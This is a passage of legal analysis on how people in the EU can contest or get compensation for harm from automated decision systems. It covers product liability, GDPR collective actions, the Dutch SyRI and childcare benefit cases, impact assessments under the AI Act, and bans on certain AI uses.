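The AI Act contains no right to compensation, so people harmed by a faulty system need to claim it under a different law. The 2024 Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) will replace a 1985 directive that did not clearly cover software. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the old rules unless somebody later modifies them substantially, for example through a major update.

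The directive treats software as a product, whether it is built into a device or runs in the cloud. It treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Unlike the AI Act, it also covers software that only follows rules written by people. It does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning after sale, and any recall. A product is not defective just because a better version exists.

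Only some kinds of damage give rise to a claim:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, other than the product itself and property used only for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes

If one of these has occurred, the person can recover the resulting financial losses, such as lost earnings. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

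The rules on evidence are probably the greatest help to people harmed by AI. Once a claimant has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. That evidence could include test results across thousands of patients or customers. The GDPR, by contrast, entitles a person to little beyond an explanation of how a company used her own data. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

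When a product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect, the court also presumes the causal link. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the court presumes a defect or causal link that the claimant shows to be likely. The recitals give the example of someone who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

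### A missed tumour and a refused benefit

Suppose a hospital buys software in 2027 to look for tumours in lung scans, and a 2028 update makes it worse at reading images from one type of scanner. The software marks a patient's scan as clear, and the radiologist agrees. Eight months later, doctors find the tumour, which has spread.

The worsening of her illness is a personal injury, so the directive covers it. The defect is harder to prove, because no diagnostic tool finds every tumour and even software that works as well as anyone could expect might have missed this one. She would therefore ask for the manufacturer's test results. If they showed that the software missed 5 tumours in 100 on that scanner before the update and 15 in 100 after it, that would be strong evidence that it had become less safe than patients may expect.

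The same numbers can be used to assess causation. If the new version misses every tumour that the old one missed, plus ten more, the probability that the update caused the system to miss her tumour is (15 − 5) / 15, or about 67%. That should be enough to call the link likely, provided that the radiologist would have acted on a warning.

The manufacturer's defences look weak here. It can't argue that the defect arose after the sale, because it controlled the update. The radiologist's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, although the manufacturer may be able to recover part of the sum from the hospital. It might also argue that it supplied only information. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product, although its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The new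 directive's recitals preserve the rule that information is not a product. But the software's function is to produce a diagnosis, whereas the column's advice was separate from the paper it was printed on. The argument might work better for a general chatbot asked about a cough.

The patient can also report the system itself. Article 73(10) of the AI Act leaves reports of injuries from medical devices to the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which requires states to encourage and enable patients to report suspected serious incidents. The authority must then make sure that the manufacturer learns of her report, and the manufacturer must either treat the event as a serious incident or explain why it is not one. The EU could have copied this procedure into the AI Act.

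The claimant flagged by the faulty update is in a much worse position. Suppose she lost 900 euros a month for five months before the agency corrected its decision. The software is a product, it malfunctioned, and the odds that the fault caused her loss are again two in three. But her 4,500 euros of missing income is a purely economic loss, which the directive does not list as damage. According to the recitals, economic loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves make a manufacturer liable.

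If the episode caused a medically recognised depression, she would have a kind of damage that can be compensated. She would still have to persuade a court that benefits software is unsafe when it endangers claimants' mental health, which seems difficult. Even if she succeeded, she could recover the cost of treatment but not the 4,500 euros, because her depression did not cause that loss.

She would have to recover the benefit itself through an ordinary appeal. For further losses, such as the costs of an eviction, she could try national law on the liability of public bodies. Article 82 of the GDPR also provides compensation, including for distress, but only if the agency or its contractor infringed the GDPR, for instance by using inaccurate data. A faulty update is not necessarily an infringement. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the government eventually set up a special scheme that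 paid recognised victims at least 30,000 euros each, but most victims of a faulty system cannot count on such a scheme.

### The AI Liability Directive that the Commission withdrew

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for some of the harm that product liability leaves out. It would have applied to claims under national law against anyone whose fault led an AI system to cause damage. It did not limit the kinds of damage, so it could have helped a job candidate who suffered discrimination, as long as national law compensated her type of loss.

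Courts could have ordered providers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. They would also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the defendant's fault had influenced the system's output. If an employer had fed irrelevant data into its recruitment software, for example, the candidate might not have had to show how those data lowered her ranking. She would still have had to prove that the employer was at fault and that the ranking harmed her.

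In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. It left open whether it would propose something else. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, also argued that a directive would not have produced uniform rules, since each country would have implemented it differently. Industry groups had said the new product liability rules were enough.

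Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, objected that the withdrawal would leave legal uncertainty and benefit large technology companies. Consumer and digital rights organisations called for new rules, preferably without any need to prove fault. Some critics noted that the announcement came on the day US Vice-President JD Vance attacked European regulation of AI at a summit in Paris, though the Commission denied giving in to American pressure.

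The Commission withdrew the directive mainly because of the politics of the proposal, not its merits. The benefits claimant's case shows that the critics are right that product liability does not fill the gap. But the directive would probably have helped her less than they suggest. Although it might have given her evidence about the update, she would still have had to show that the agency or its supplier was at fault, and the legal system might not have compensated purely economic loss at all.

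## Claims by groups and organisations

Some faults can be seen only by comparing many decisions. Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women, all of whom would repay, apply to a bank for loans, and the bank's software wrongly refuses 200 of the men and 400 of the women. Every refused file contains something that could worry a lender, such as a gap in employment or a short credit history. An employee who reviews one woman's refusal will probably find it reasonable, because nothing in her file shows that the software makes this mistake twice as often with women.

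A few more files would not help much. A lawyer who saw the files of 100 men and 100 women would expect about 4 wrongful refusals among the men and 8 among the women. But software with the same 6% error rate for both sexes would produce a gap of four or more by chance in over a quarter of such samples. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the expected numbers are 40 and 80, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large. Unlike the bank, a refused applicant cannot assemble a sample of this size.

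Individual reviews would not close the gap either. If one in ten of the wrongly refused applicants asks for a review and every review succeeds, 180 men and 360 women still have no loan.

The gap may be lawful, because under EU equality law a neutral practice that puts women at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination only if the bank cannot justify it. Statistics can be decisive because they can shift the burden of proof to the bank, which must then show that it did not discriminate. An organisation is better placed to collect them than any one of the 400 women.

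### Who may act for others, and what they can obtain

Article 80(1) of the GDPR lets a person instruct a non-profit organisation that has public-interest aims and is active in data protection to act for her. The organisation can complain to an authority or go to court on her behalf, and can claim compensation if national law allows it. This saves her much of the work, but she still has to suspect a problem and find the organisation. Under Article 80(2), a member state may also let such organisations complain and sue without anyone's instructions, though not for compensation.

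The Court of Justice has interpreted the option broadly. Germany's federation of consumer organisations sued Meta over data protection on Facebook. Agence Europe's *According to CJEU, GDPR allows representative actions against alleged infringement* reports that the Court held that national law may let an association sue without a mandate and without showing that the company infringed a particular person's rights. In 2024 the Court added that such a claim can concern a failure to give users the information the GDPR requires. Where national law permits, an association could therefore sue a lender that conceals its automated scoring without first finding an applicant who noticed it.

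Whether organisations can claim compensation is more contentious. A Dutch foundation, SDBN, is suing Amazon on behalf of about 5 million account holders for what it regards as unlawful use of personal data, according to Privacy-Web's *Rechtbank Rotterdam stelt prejudiciele vragen over collectieve actie tegen Amazon* (2024). Dutch law can bind people to such an action unless they opt out. In August 2025 the Rotterdam court asked the Court of Justice, among other questions, whether an organisation may claim damages under the GDPR for people who never instructed it (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-523/25, Stichting Data Bescherming Nederland*, 2025). A recital of the GDPR suggests that this is not allowed, but people can leave the Dutch action at two points, so those who stay have arguably accepted it. The Court of Justice has apparently not ruled yet. Its answer would also apply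 to a claim for everyone whom a credit bureau had unlawfully scored, although the Amazon case is not about AI decisions.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2020/1828* (2020), known as the Representative Actions Directive, gives consumer organisations broader powers to sue. Every member state must let approved bodies, called qualified entities, sue companies that break any of the EU laws listed in the directive's annex, including the GDPR. The European Commission's *Article 110*, a provision of the AI Act, adds the Act to that list.

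The AI Act gives a person who complains to a market surveillance authority no right to an answer. A qualified entity, however, can take the same infringement to a court or, in some countries, to an administrative authority, which has to decide the case. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining collective redress* that such an entity can obtain an order to stop a practice without proving that anyone lost money. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply in December 2027, a consumer association could ask a court to forbid a bank from using its scoring system without the human oversight that the Act requires. The order would protect every applicant, including those who never heard of the case.

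The directive is less useful for compensation, because it lets organisations pursue remedies that other laws provide but does not create new ones. As the AI Act provides no compensation, an association would have to rely on the GDPR or national law. Most countries also require people to opt in to a compensation claim, and the losing side pays the winner's costs, a risk that a small association may be unable to take. Even a successful claim may pay little. Rijo describes a British case about card fees, brought for some 44 million adults, that settled for £200 million, roughly 1.4% of the original claim. About 5% of those eligible were expected to collect anything.

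The directive also protects only consumers, and only against traders. A refused borrower is a consumer, but a job candidate probably is not, and a welfare agency deciding on benefits is not acting as a trader. Equality law partly covers the candidate, since EU directives require states to let associations with a legitimate interest support discrimination claims or bring them with the victim's approval. Whether a group can act for a benefits claimant depends largely on who may sue the government under national law.

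The Framework Convention's article on remedies provides for complaints by "persons concerned" and does not mention organisations. Paragraph 100 of the Explanatory Report adds that effective redress may include complaints by public interest organisations "in some situations", in accordance with a party's domestic legal system. A party whose law excludes such complaints could therefore continue to exclude them. The Council of Europe's 2020 recommendation went further by extending the right to contest to groups, but it is not binding.

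### How organisations stopped SyRI

Dutch law is unusually generous about who may sue the government, which made possible the best-known European challenge to a welfare system, the case against SyRI. SyRI, short for "system risk indication" in Dutch, was software the government used to look for benefit and tax fraud. At the request of municipalities and other public bodies, the social affairs ministry linked their files, which could include 17 categories of data, such as work, housing, debts and benefits. A risk model assigned points for suspicious combinations. If someone scored above a threshold and an analyst agreed that the case deserved investigation, the ministry issued a "risk report", which it could keep for up to two years. The law did not require the ministry to tell the person.

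In March 2018 a coalition sued the Dutch state to end the use of SyRI. The coalition included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, two civil rights and privacy groups, an association of psychotherapy practices, a national council of benefit clients and two well-known writers. The trade union federation FNV joined later. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the Hague District Court first had to decide who could bring the case. It rejected the writers' claims because they had not shown a concrete link between SyRI and their own lives, and the client council's claim because the council was not a legal person. The four remaining organisations could proceed under a provision of the Dutch Civil Code that lets foundations and associations sue to protect the interests of others.

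If the writers had sued alone, the case would have ended there. A resident whom SyRI had flagged would have had a better claim, but she probably would not have known that she had been flagged. She could ask whether the register contained a report on her, but few people ask without a reason.

The organisations relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The state accepted that SyRI interfered with this right, so the court had to decide whether the interference was justified. The court agreed with the state that fighting fraud was important enough to justify some interference, and that the government should use new technology to fight it. But it found that the law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and people's privacy, for two main reasons.

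One reason was secrecy. The state described the model as a simple decision tree but would not disclose it, arguing that people might adapt their behaviour. The court said it could not verify this description, or tell whether anybody had properly validated the model or whether the safeguards were enough to prevent the software from linking fraud to poverty or a migrant background. The risk of such links worried the court more because the government had used SyRI only in what it regarded as problem neighbourhoods. The other reason was the amount of data. Each public body judged for itself whether its own files were necessary, and nobody independent examined beforehand whether a project needed all of them together.

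Secrecy usually harms the person who contests a decision, because she has to show what went wrong. In the SyRI case it harmed the state, because the organisations contested the law itself. The state had to justify the law's interference with everyone's privacy, and it had withheld the evidence it needed to do so. If a flagged resident had instead appealed against a cut in her benefits, the agency could have justified the cut with whatever its inspectors found at her home, and the risk model might never have come up.

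The court declared that the provisions on SyRI were not binding on the four organisations and those whose interests they represented. Privacy First, one of the organisations, represented all citizens of the Netherlands. The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI. On the three tests for a corrective provision, the action came after the system was in use, but it challenged the system itself, and its outcome removed the legal basis for using SyRI on anyone.

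The court refused the organisations' requests to order the state to disclose the risk models of two projects and to destroy the data it had collected. It also left open whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, although it found that a report significantly affected the person it concerned. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* calls the judgment a pioneering example of resistance to such systems, but calls it regrettable that the court accepted fraud detection as a "pressing social need".

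The main limit of the SyRI judgment is that the court condemned the law "in its current form", which left parliament free to pass a better one. In 2024 parliament adopted a wider law on data sharing between public bodies and others, which opponents had nicknamed "Super SyRI". The organisations had successfully contested the use of one system, but they had not established that the state may not use software to search for fraud.

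### The childcare benefits affair

While the SyRI case was in court, another Dutch scandal was slowly emerging. For more than a decade, the tax office had wrongly treated thousands of parents on childcare benefits as fraudsters. It often demanded back a whole year's benefits over a small mistake. A mother who had received 12,000 euros, for example, could owe all of it for failing to prove that she had paid her own contribution of a few hundred euros. Some families lost their homes.

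From 2013 the tax office also used software that scored applications by risk, and staff checked those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority later found that the software had used lack of Dutch nationality as a risk indicator, and that this was discriminatory.

The parents could appeal, and many did. But until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court held that the law required the tax office to reclaim the full amount. A parent with a missing receipt therefore lost, however minor the mistake. Each appeal also concerned only the demand for repayment, not why the tax office had chosen to check that parent, so the courts could hear one case after another without examining the risk model.

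The software was only one cause of the harm. The harsh repayment rule and officials' suspicion of entire childcare agencies also caused much of it, and even a perfectly accurate model would have sent parents into a system that punished small mistakes severely. But the software influenced who had to go through that system, and individual appeals were badly suited to revealing this influence.

Individual appeals did eventually help by producing some of the evidence, but it meant little until somebody put the cases together. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, noticed that many parents who used the same childcare agency had the same problem, and she kept litigating for years. The national ombudsman criticised the tax office in 2017, and journalists and members of parliament kept up the pressure. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called what had happened an unprecedented injustice, and the government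 resigned the following month.

The comparison with SyRI is limited because the organisations in that case challenged a law under a human rights treaty, while most parents disputed a sum of money. A collective action against the childcare system might have failed, given how strictly the courts read the law at the time. But the claimants could at least have asked a court to look at how the tax office selected people.

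### Two actions against companies

Few collective actions over private companies' automated decisions have produced a result so far. One of the clearest examples involves the food delivery company Deliveroo, whose Italian couriers booked shifts through an app that let those with better scores choose first. Couriers lost points if they missed a booked shift or cancelled too late, even if they were ill or on strike.

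Three trade unions sued Deliveroo over its system for booking courier shifts. They sued under the Italian law that implements the EU's employment equality directive. That law lets unions act where discrimination affects a group whose members they cannot readily identify. In December 2020 the Bologna labour court found the system indirectly discriminatory because, in essence, treating all absences alike put couriers with a protected reason for being absent at a disadvantage. The court ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions 50,000 euros and publicise the ruling, but it did not compensate individual couriers for lost shifts. Deliveroo had already abandoned the system, so the judgment mainly established that a company can be liable for factors its ranking does not take into account.

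Plaintiffs in an American class action obtained both money and a change in the system. Mary Louis was refused a flat because of a score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, although she had a housing voucher that would have paid much of her rent. She and others argued that the score did not account for vouchers and disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. In November 2024 a federal court approved a settlement of about 2.3 million dollars. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing but also agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless independent experts validated the score. A European consumer association could seek a similar commitment from a credit bureau, though the AI Act's high-risk rules would not help it in a case about tenants.

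### Are individual rights worth having?

These cases bear on a long-running dispute about whether the law should give individuals rights to contest AI decisions or concentrate on regulating the systems. Critics of individual rights argue that such rights leave the work of contesting decisions to the person least able to do it. A former Princeton researcher told Canadian legislators, in testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca, that contesting the use of personal data had been "financially, emotionally and physically exhausting", even with expertise and resources, and doubted that a single mother or a teenager could do the same.

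Critics also argue that individual rights are poorly suited to harms spread across many people. Verfassungsblog's *Proactive Contestation of AI Decision-making* (2022) observes that legal remedies generally concern a decision's effect on specific people, so it is difficult to litigate when AI harms a society as a whole but each person only slightly. It calls for more litigation by public interest organisations, which can challenge the rules and commercial practices behind the decisions. Kaminski and Malgieri, in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, describe a related shift in privacy and AI law towards addressing group harms and giving affected groups a part in governing the systems.

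Kaminski and Urban defend an individual right "in addition" to regulation of whole systems. They argue partly from due process, the idea that someone who faces a serious decision deserves a hearing because she is a person with reasons of her own, whether or not the hearing improves overall accuracy. They also argue, in a passage that Verfassungsblog quotes, that contestation "reveals whether a decisional system is unfair, inconsistent, arbitrary, unpredictable, or irrational".

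The argument from respect holds up well. Suppose a regulator makes the bank in the first example reduce its error rate for women from 8% to 4%. This is a great improvement, but the software still wrongly refuses 200 of the 5,000 women. These women need somebody to look at their own files, because an audit will not get any of them a loan and a regulator may reasonably consider the system good enough.

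Contestation seems to expose a faulty system only if somebody can compare the cases and has the power or publicity to act on what the comparison shows. Dutch parents contested decisions for years, and the courts that heard them did not recognise the injustice. In the Australian robodebt affair, the tribunal found a general fault, but the government continued the scheme. A law could make exposure more likely, for example by requiring organisations to publish how many decisions people contest, on what grounds, and how the results differ between groups. The reversal figures that platforms publish under the Digital Services Act do not have to show such differences.

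The GDPR leaves companies and regulators to work out many of its rules together. Kaminski's earlier paper, *Binary Governance* (2019), argues that individual rights can help to make this arrangement legitimate where the public has no other way to hold it to account. A critic could reply that a right hardly anyone manages to use may make a system look more legitimate than it is.

Collective action has weaknesses too. Verfassungsblog acknowledges that organisations appoint themselves to represent the public, often work with profit-seeking law firms, and may depend on crowdfunding. They have to choose cases they can win, which may leave out people with less appealing stories. None of the claimants The Hague District Court admitted in the SyRI case had been flagged by the system. The SyRI and Deliveroo cases still had much broader results than individual appeals, which supports giving organisations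 the right to sue in their own name without first finding a victim. The cases do not support abolishing the individual right, because neither ruling reopened anybody's case.

Individual and collective rights also depend on each other for evidence. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women each ask the bank for their data and scores under the GDPR, an association can combine the answers and look for a gap between the two groups. The sample would be imperfect, because people who feel wronged are more likely to take part, but it might persuade a court to order the bank to disclose the complete figures, as the Representative Actions Directive allows. Naranjo and Day (2026) warn in *Digital Omnibus Moves Forward, Trampling Fundamental Rights* that the proposed changes to the GDPR would make it harder for people to obtain their data. If so, the changes would weaken collective claims as well as individual ones.

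## Objecting before a system is used

*Preventive contestation* is a challenge to a system's purpose, data or design before anyone uses it on people. The Dutch government had already searched several neighbourhoods with SyRI before a court stopped it, and an earlier objection might have spared the residents. Preventive contestation can overlap with contestation of use, which questions whether AI should do a task at all. Suppose a benefits agency is planning software to detect fraud. A tenants' association contests the design if it asks the agency to drop one risk factor, and contests the use if it argues that caseworkers should check claims without such software.

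The legal scholar Marco Almada argued for prevention in 2019. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* quotes him as wanting people to be able to "contest the hypotheses and design choices made at each stage". Hypotheses are difficult to challenge once a system is in use. If the agency assumes that people who change address three times a year are more likely to cheat, a woman flagged on that basis gains nothing by proving that her addresses are correct. Before launch, the tenants' association could point out that people with insecure leases move often, and the agency could test its assumption on old cases before anyone lost money.

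The table lists what affected people can do at each stage before use. It includes national law where EU rules rely on it.

| Stage | A say | A veto | A right to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice to use AI | Public consultation, if the government finds it appropriate (Framework Convention) | None, though a legislature can ban a use | Only where national law allows a challenge to the legislation behind the system |
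| Purchase | None | None | Rival bidders, but normally not the people affected |
| Design | None in the AI Act | None | None specific to this stage |
| Impact assessment | "Where appropriate" under the GDPR; always for platform workers | None, though a data protection authority can ban the processing | Difficult before the processing starts |
| Launch | Workers' representatives in many workplaces | Works councils in some countries, within limits | Works councils in some countries |

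### Why design methods rarely end in "do not build it"

Researchers have proposed many methods for designing AI systems that people can contest, but most of these start after somebody has decided to build the system. Hirsbrunner and colleagues trace this to a difference in motives. Designers usually want objections because these make a system more reliable and acceptable, so abandoning the project would count as a failure. Other people object on principle, for example because they think no computer can judge a person's character. For them, and sometimes for the organisation that would use the system, stopping the project may be the best result.

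Hirsbrunner and colleagues therefore find it hard to imagine a design framework that would end a project because people could not effectively contest the system. Their argument is plausible, though it is based on incentives rather than a count of frameworks. A design team that invites the tenants' association to a workshop will ask how to improve the fraud software, because the team's budget and jobs depend on having software to improve.

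They worked on a German project to develop AI for police intelligence, in which ethicists and legal scholars made up a third of the consortium and attended all the status meetings. Even this unusually close involvement did not reach the people affected. Someone the police might wrongly suspect may see the project quite differently from a legal scholar.

Binding law adds little at this stage. The Framework Convention mostly excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to identify foreseeable risks, but not to consult the people at risk. It also presumes that a provider complies if it follows harmonised technical standards, so the committees that write those standards will settle many design questions, and the people affected, such as benefits claimants, are unlikely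 to sit on them. Hirsbrunner and colleagues suggest that standards could treat contestation of use as one of the signs that a system is contestable, which would at least prompt designers to consider it.

### Buying a system

Many public bodies buy their AI systems. A buyer normally begins by identifying and justifying its need, and that is a natural time to ask whether it needs AI at all. But *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* finds it generally unclear whether people outside a procurement procedure can challenge it, even when the system is meant for public purposes. The Framework Convention may cover purchases by public authorities, but it is an open question whether this would let anyone contest the reasons for a purchase.

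Under EU procurement law, member states must provide a review procedure for companies with an interest in a public contract. The buyer normally has to wait at least ten days after choosing a winner before it signs, and a software company that lost the bid can use this time to ask for a suspension. The claimants whom the software will assess have no such right under EU law, because the rules exist to protect fair competition between suppliers. Member states may open the procedure to more people but don't have to.

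Even an objector with a right to be heard would struggle to get information. Hirsbrunner and colleagues cite work by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of British regulators, which found that buyers may lack the expertise to examine what they are buying and sellers may limit what they disclose. Confidentiality can also prevent independent tests. If the agency doesn't know whether the training data resemble its claimants, the tenants' association has little chance of finding out. Secrecy is worst in security, where mistakes can have severe consequences.

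A public buyer has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract, so it could solve part of this problem then by insisting on a contractual right to test the software and publish the results.

### Impact assessments without the people affected

Article 27 of the AI Act is the nearest the Act comes to a duty to reconsider before using a system. It will apply to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Most private employers are outside it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, sets out what a deployer must describe:

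- how, for how long and how often it will use the system
- which groups the system is likely to affect, and the specific risks to them
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its "complaint mechanisms"

The duty to describe complaint mechanisms covers complaints made after something has gone wrong. An agency must plan how to handle objections to the software's results, but it does not have to hear objections to its plans for the software before using it.

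Article 27 does not require deployers to consult anyone, though a recital suggests that they could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 would have required larger deployers to involve representatives of affected groups as far as possible and allow six weeks for responses. It would also have barred deployers from using a system if they could not find a way to mitigate the risks. Both rules were dropped in negotiations with the member states' governments.

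In the final text, the deployer notifies the market surveillance authority of the results and does not have to wait for an answer. Article 27 does not forbid using a system even if the results are alarming. But Article 26(5) requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think it may endanger people's rights. An agency whose assessment gives it such a reason could hardly justify starting to use the system.

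The deployer may also rely on earlier assessments "in similar cases", including one by the provider. If 40 towns buy the same fraud-detection software, all 40 could cite the provider's assessment, although the towns may differ in housing, poverty and migration.

The duty's start date leaves another gap. An agency that starts using a system in November 2027 does so a month before the duty takes effect. As a public deployer, it must comply with the Act by August 2030, but an assessment made then would come after the system was first used.

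The Act's registration requirement could help objectors indirectly. Public authorities must register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database before they start, with a summary of the assessment. An organisation that checks the database might therefore learn of the fraud software before it flags anyone. The organisation may not have long to react, because the Act sets no minimum period between registration and use. It also cannot see entries on policing, migration and border control, which are not public.

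The GDPR is somewhat stronger and already applies. An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes data in ways likely to create a high risk, and must seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate". It can limit this consultation to protect commercial or public interests. If the assessment shows a high risk that the organisation can't sufficiently reduce, it must consult the data protection authority, which normally has eight weeks to give advice and can ban the processing. An outside body can therefore stop a system before its first use, but the people affected cannot make the organisation start the procedure.

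They would also find it hard to sue. The GDPR gives people rights to complain and to go to court over the processing of their own data, and before launch the agency may not have processed any of it. A claimant is in a better position if the agency used her old file to train the software and she can find that out.

The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act lets deployers copy relevant parts of the data protection assessment into the Article 27 assessment. The European Union has also asked the AI Office for a questionnaire, possibly with an automated tool. These changes will save work, but a form that software can fill in may not make anybody reconsider the system. The AI Office could easily improve the questionnaire by asking whom the deployer consulted and what those people said.

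### HUDERIA and UNESCO's assessment

The Council of Europe has a more thorough method, HUDERIA, for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) describes the method as guidance without legal force, which states may use, adapt or ignore. It has four elements: an analysis of the system's context and risks, engagement with stakeholders, a detailed assessment, and a plan to reduce harm.

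The first element includes what HUDERIA calls "zero questions", which help a team decide whether to build or use the system at all. One is whether existing processes would solve the problem better. The benefits agency might find that a yearly letter asking claimants to confirm their income catches most errors without any software. Others are whether the system's effects would be fair across groups, whether the data are good enough, and how people might misuse the system. HUDERIA expressly allows the team to conclude that nobody should develop or deploy the system because it is incompatible with human rights.

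This makes HUDERIA a partial exception to the pattern Hirsbrunner and colleagues describe. But none of the zero questions is about whether people could effectively contest the system. A questionnaire for police forces by Interpol and UNICRI, a UN research institute on crime, does include a question on how likely it is that a lack of ways to challenge the system will harm people. The result is a risk rating, and a police force can consider it and still go ahead with the system.

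The order of the steps in HUDERIA is a more serious problem. A team would normally answer the zero questions before it engages with stakeholders, so the people affected join after the initial decision to proceed. They mainly supply information about possible harm and ways to reduce it. The team may change the order, but it may also skip the engagement altogether, and the authorities or the project team make the final choice of process. As of the April 2026 edition, the Council of Europe had not yet developed the detailed resources for deciding whom to involve and how.

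UNESCO's 2021 recommendation similarly calls on governments to introduce ethical impact assessments, particularly for public authorities, and to use them to encourage citizens to participate. It also says that anyone who chooses to use AI should justify the choice as appropriate and proportionate to a legitimate aim. UNESCO published an assessment tool in 2023 that starts with proportionality. An objector could use the tool to ask a ministry good questions, but neither text obliges the ministry to answer or lets the objector stop the project.

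### Moratoria and bans under the Framework Convention

The Framework Convention would make some of this binding on states once it is in force. Under Article 16, their measures for managing AI risks must "consider, where appropriate, the perspectives of relevant stakeholders", in particular people whose rights the system may affect. A government can consider a perspective without asking anyone for it. The Explanatory Report adds that the duty applies "to the extent practicable", and mentions outside technical experts and civil society as examples of stakeholders. A ministry could therefore ask an outside expert what benefits claimants are likely to think of a system, without asking the claimants themselves.

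Article 16(4) requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or another measure for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The party itself decides which uses are incompatible, and a government is unlikely to decide this about a facial recognition system it has just bought. Nobody has a right to demand the assessment.

The Explanatory Report treats bans as a serious step. States should first examine whether they can reduce the risk in other ways, and should set up review procedures for lifting bans or responding to new unacceptable practices. The report also notes the importance of public consultation when states discuss such measures.

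Article 19 of the treaty supports consultation more generally, on "important questions" about AI. The Council of Europe suggests citizen juries, public hearings and surveys, and mentions the early stages of design as a possible subject. Governments choose the topics and how often to consult. A citizen jury on AI in welfare could well influence a ministry, but a claimant could not sue the ministry for failing to hold one.

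### Bans as objections that the legislature has settled

Article 5 of the AI Act contains the EU's clearest rules on whether AI should be used for a task at all. It prohibits, among other things, social scoring, predicting from profiling alone that a person will commit a crime, and inferring emotions at work or in schools except for medical or safety reasons. Someone who relies on a ban does not have to prove that the system made a mistake or harmed them. If a school announces that it will use software to infer pupils' emotions, a parent can object that the law forbids it, however accurate the software is.

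The parent can complain to the market surveillance authority, as can anyone else, and the authority can keep the system out of the school. Consumer associations can ask a court for an order where the directive on representative actions applies. The AI Act gives individuals no express right to sue, so it is less clear whether the parent could sue the school herself. She might rely on a 2002 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that a fruit grower must be able to sue a competitor for selling grapes in breach of EU quality standards. The Court reasoned that such claims help make a regulation effective. That reasoning seems at least as strong for a rule that protects children as for a quality standard for grapes, but the Court has not yet applied it to Article 5.

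The legislature also rejects some objections when it writes the law. In 2023 the European Parliament voted for a ban without exceptions on live facial recognition in public places. The final text lets the police use it for certain purposes, such as finding missing persons or preventing a terrorist attack, if national law allows this. A resident who considers any such use wrong can still lobby her own parliament not to pass that law, but once it passes, Article 5 no longer supports her objection to the uses it allows.

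For facial recognition on recorded footage, the AI Act generally requires the police to get authorisation before searching for a suspect, or within 48 hours. The authorisation must come from a court, or from an administrative body whose decisions are binding and open to review by a court. If the court or body refuses, the police must stop that search and delete the data. The suspect has no part in the decision, which covers only that search and not whether the police should have the system.

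Bans can also come late, as with the European Union's new ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) refer to the "widespread use" of such systems since the original Act, which means that many people had already become victims. The ban is still preventive for people who have not yet been harmed. A woman who discovers an app that undresses people in photographs can complain about it before anyone has used it on a photograph of her.

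A provider does not infringe the ban if it did not intend its system to produce such images and took reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them, even if somebody gets around those measures. A person who deliberately gets around them does infringe the ban. The European Union also notes that victims keep their remedies under national law, for example for violations of privacy or of the right to their own image.

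The Commission has to consider each year whether the list of prohibited practices needs changing. People can send it evidence or petition the European Parliament, but they can't require either institution to add a ban.

### Workers have more of a say

Workers are better placed than loan applicants or benefits claimants to object before a system is used, because labour law already gives their representatives a role in how companies are run. Article 26(7) of the AI Act adds slightly to this role by requiring employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The European Parliament had proposed that employers consult the representatives with a view to reaching an agreement, but the final article only requires employers to inform them. It also does not protect job candidates, who are not yet workers.

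Other laws can turn this notice into a real opportunity to object. Under a 2002 directive, employers above a certain size must consult employees' representatives on decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre, France, ordered a company to suspend new AI tools because it had begun a pilot before its works council had finished the consultation. A French works council can delay such a project but not forbid it. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If they can't agree, a conciliation board decides and can overrule the works council.

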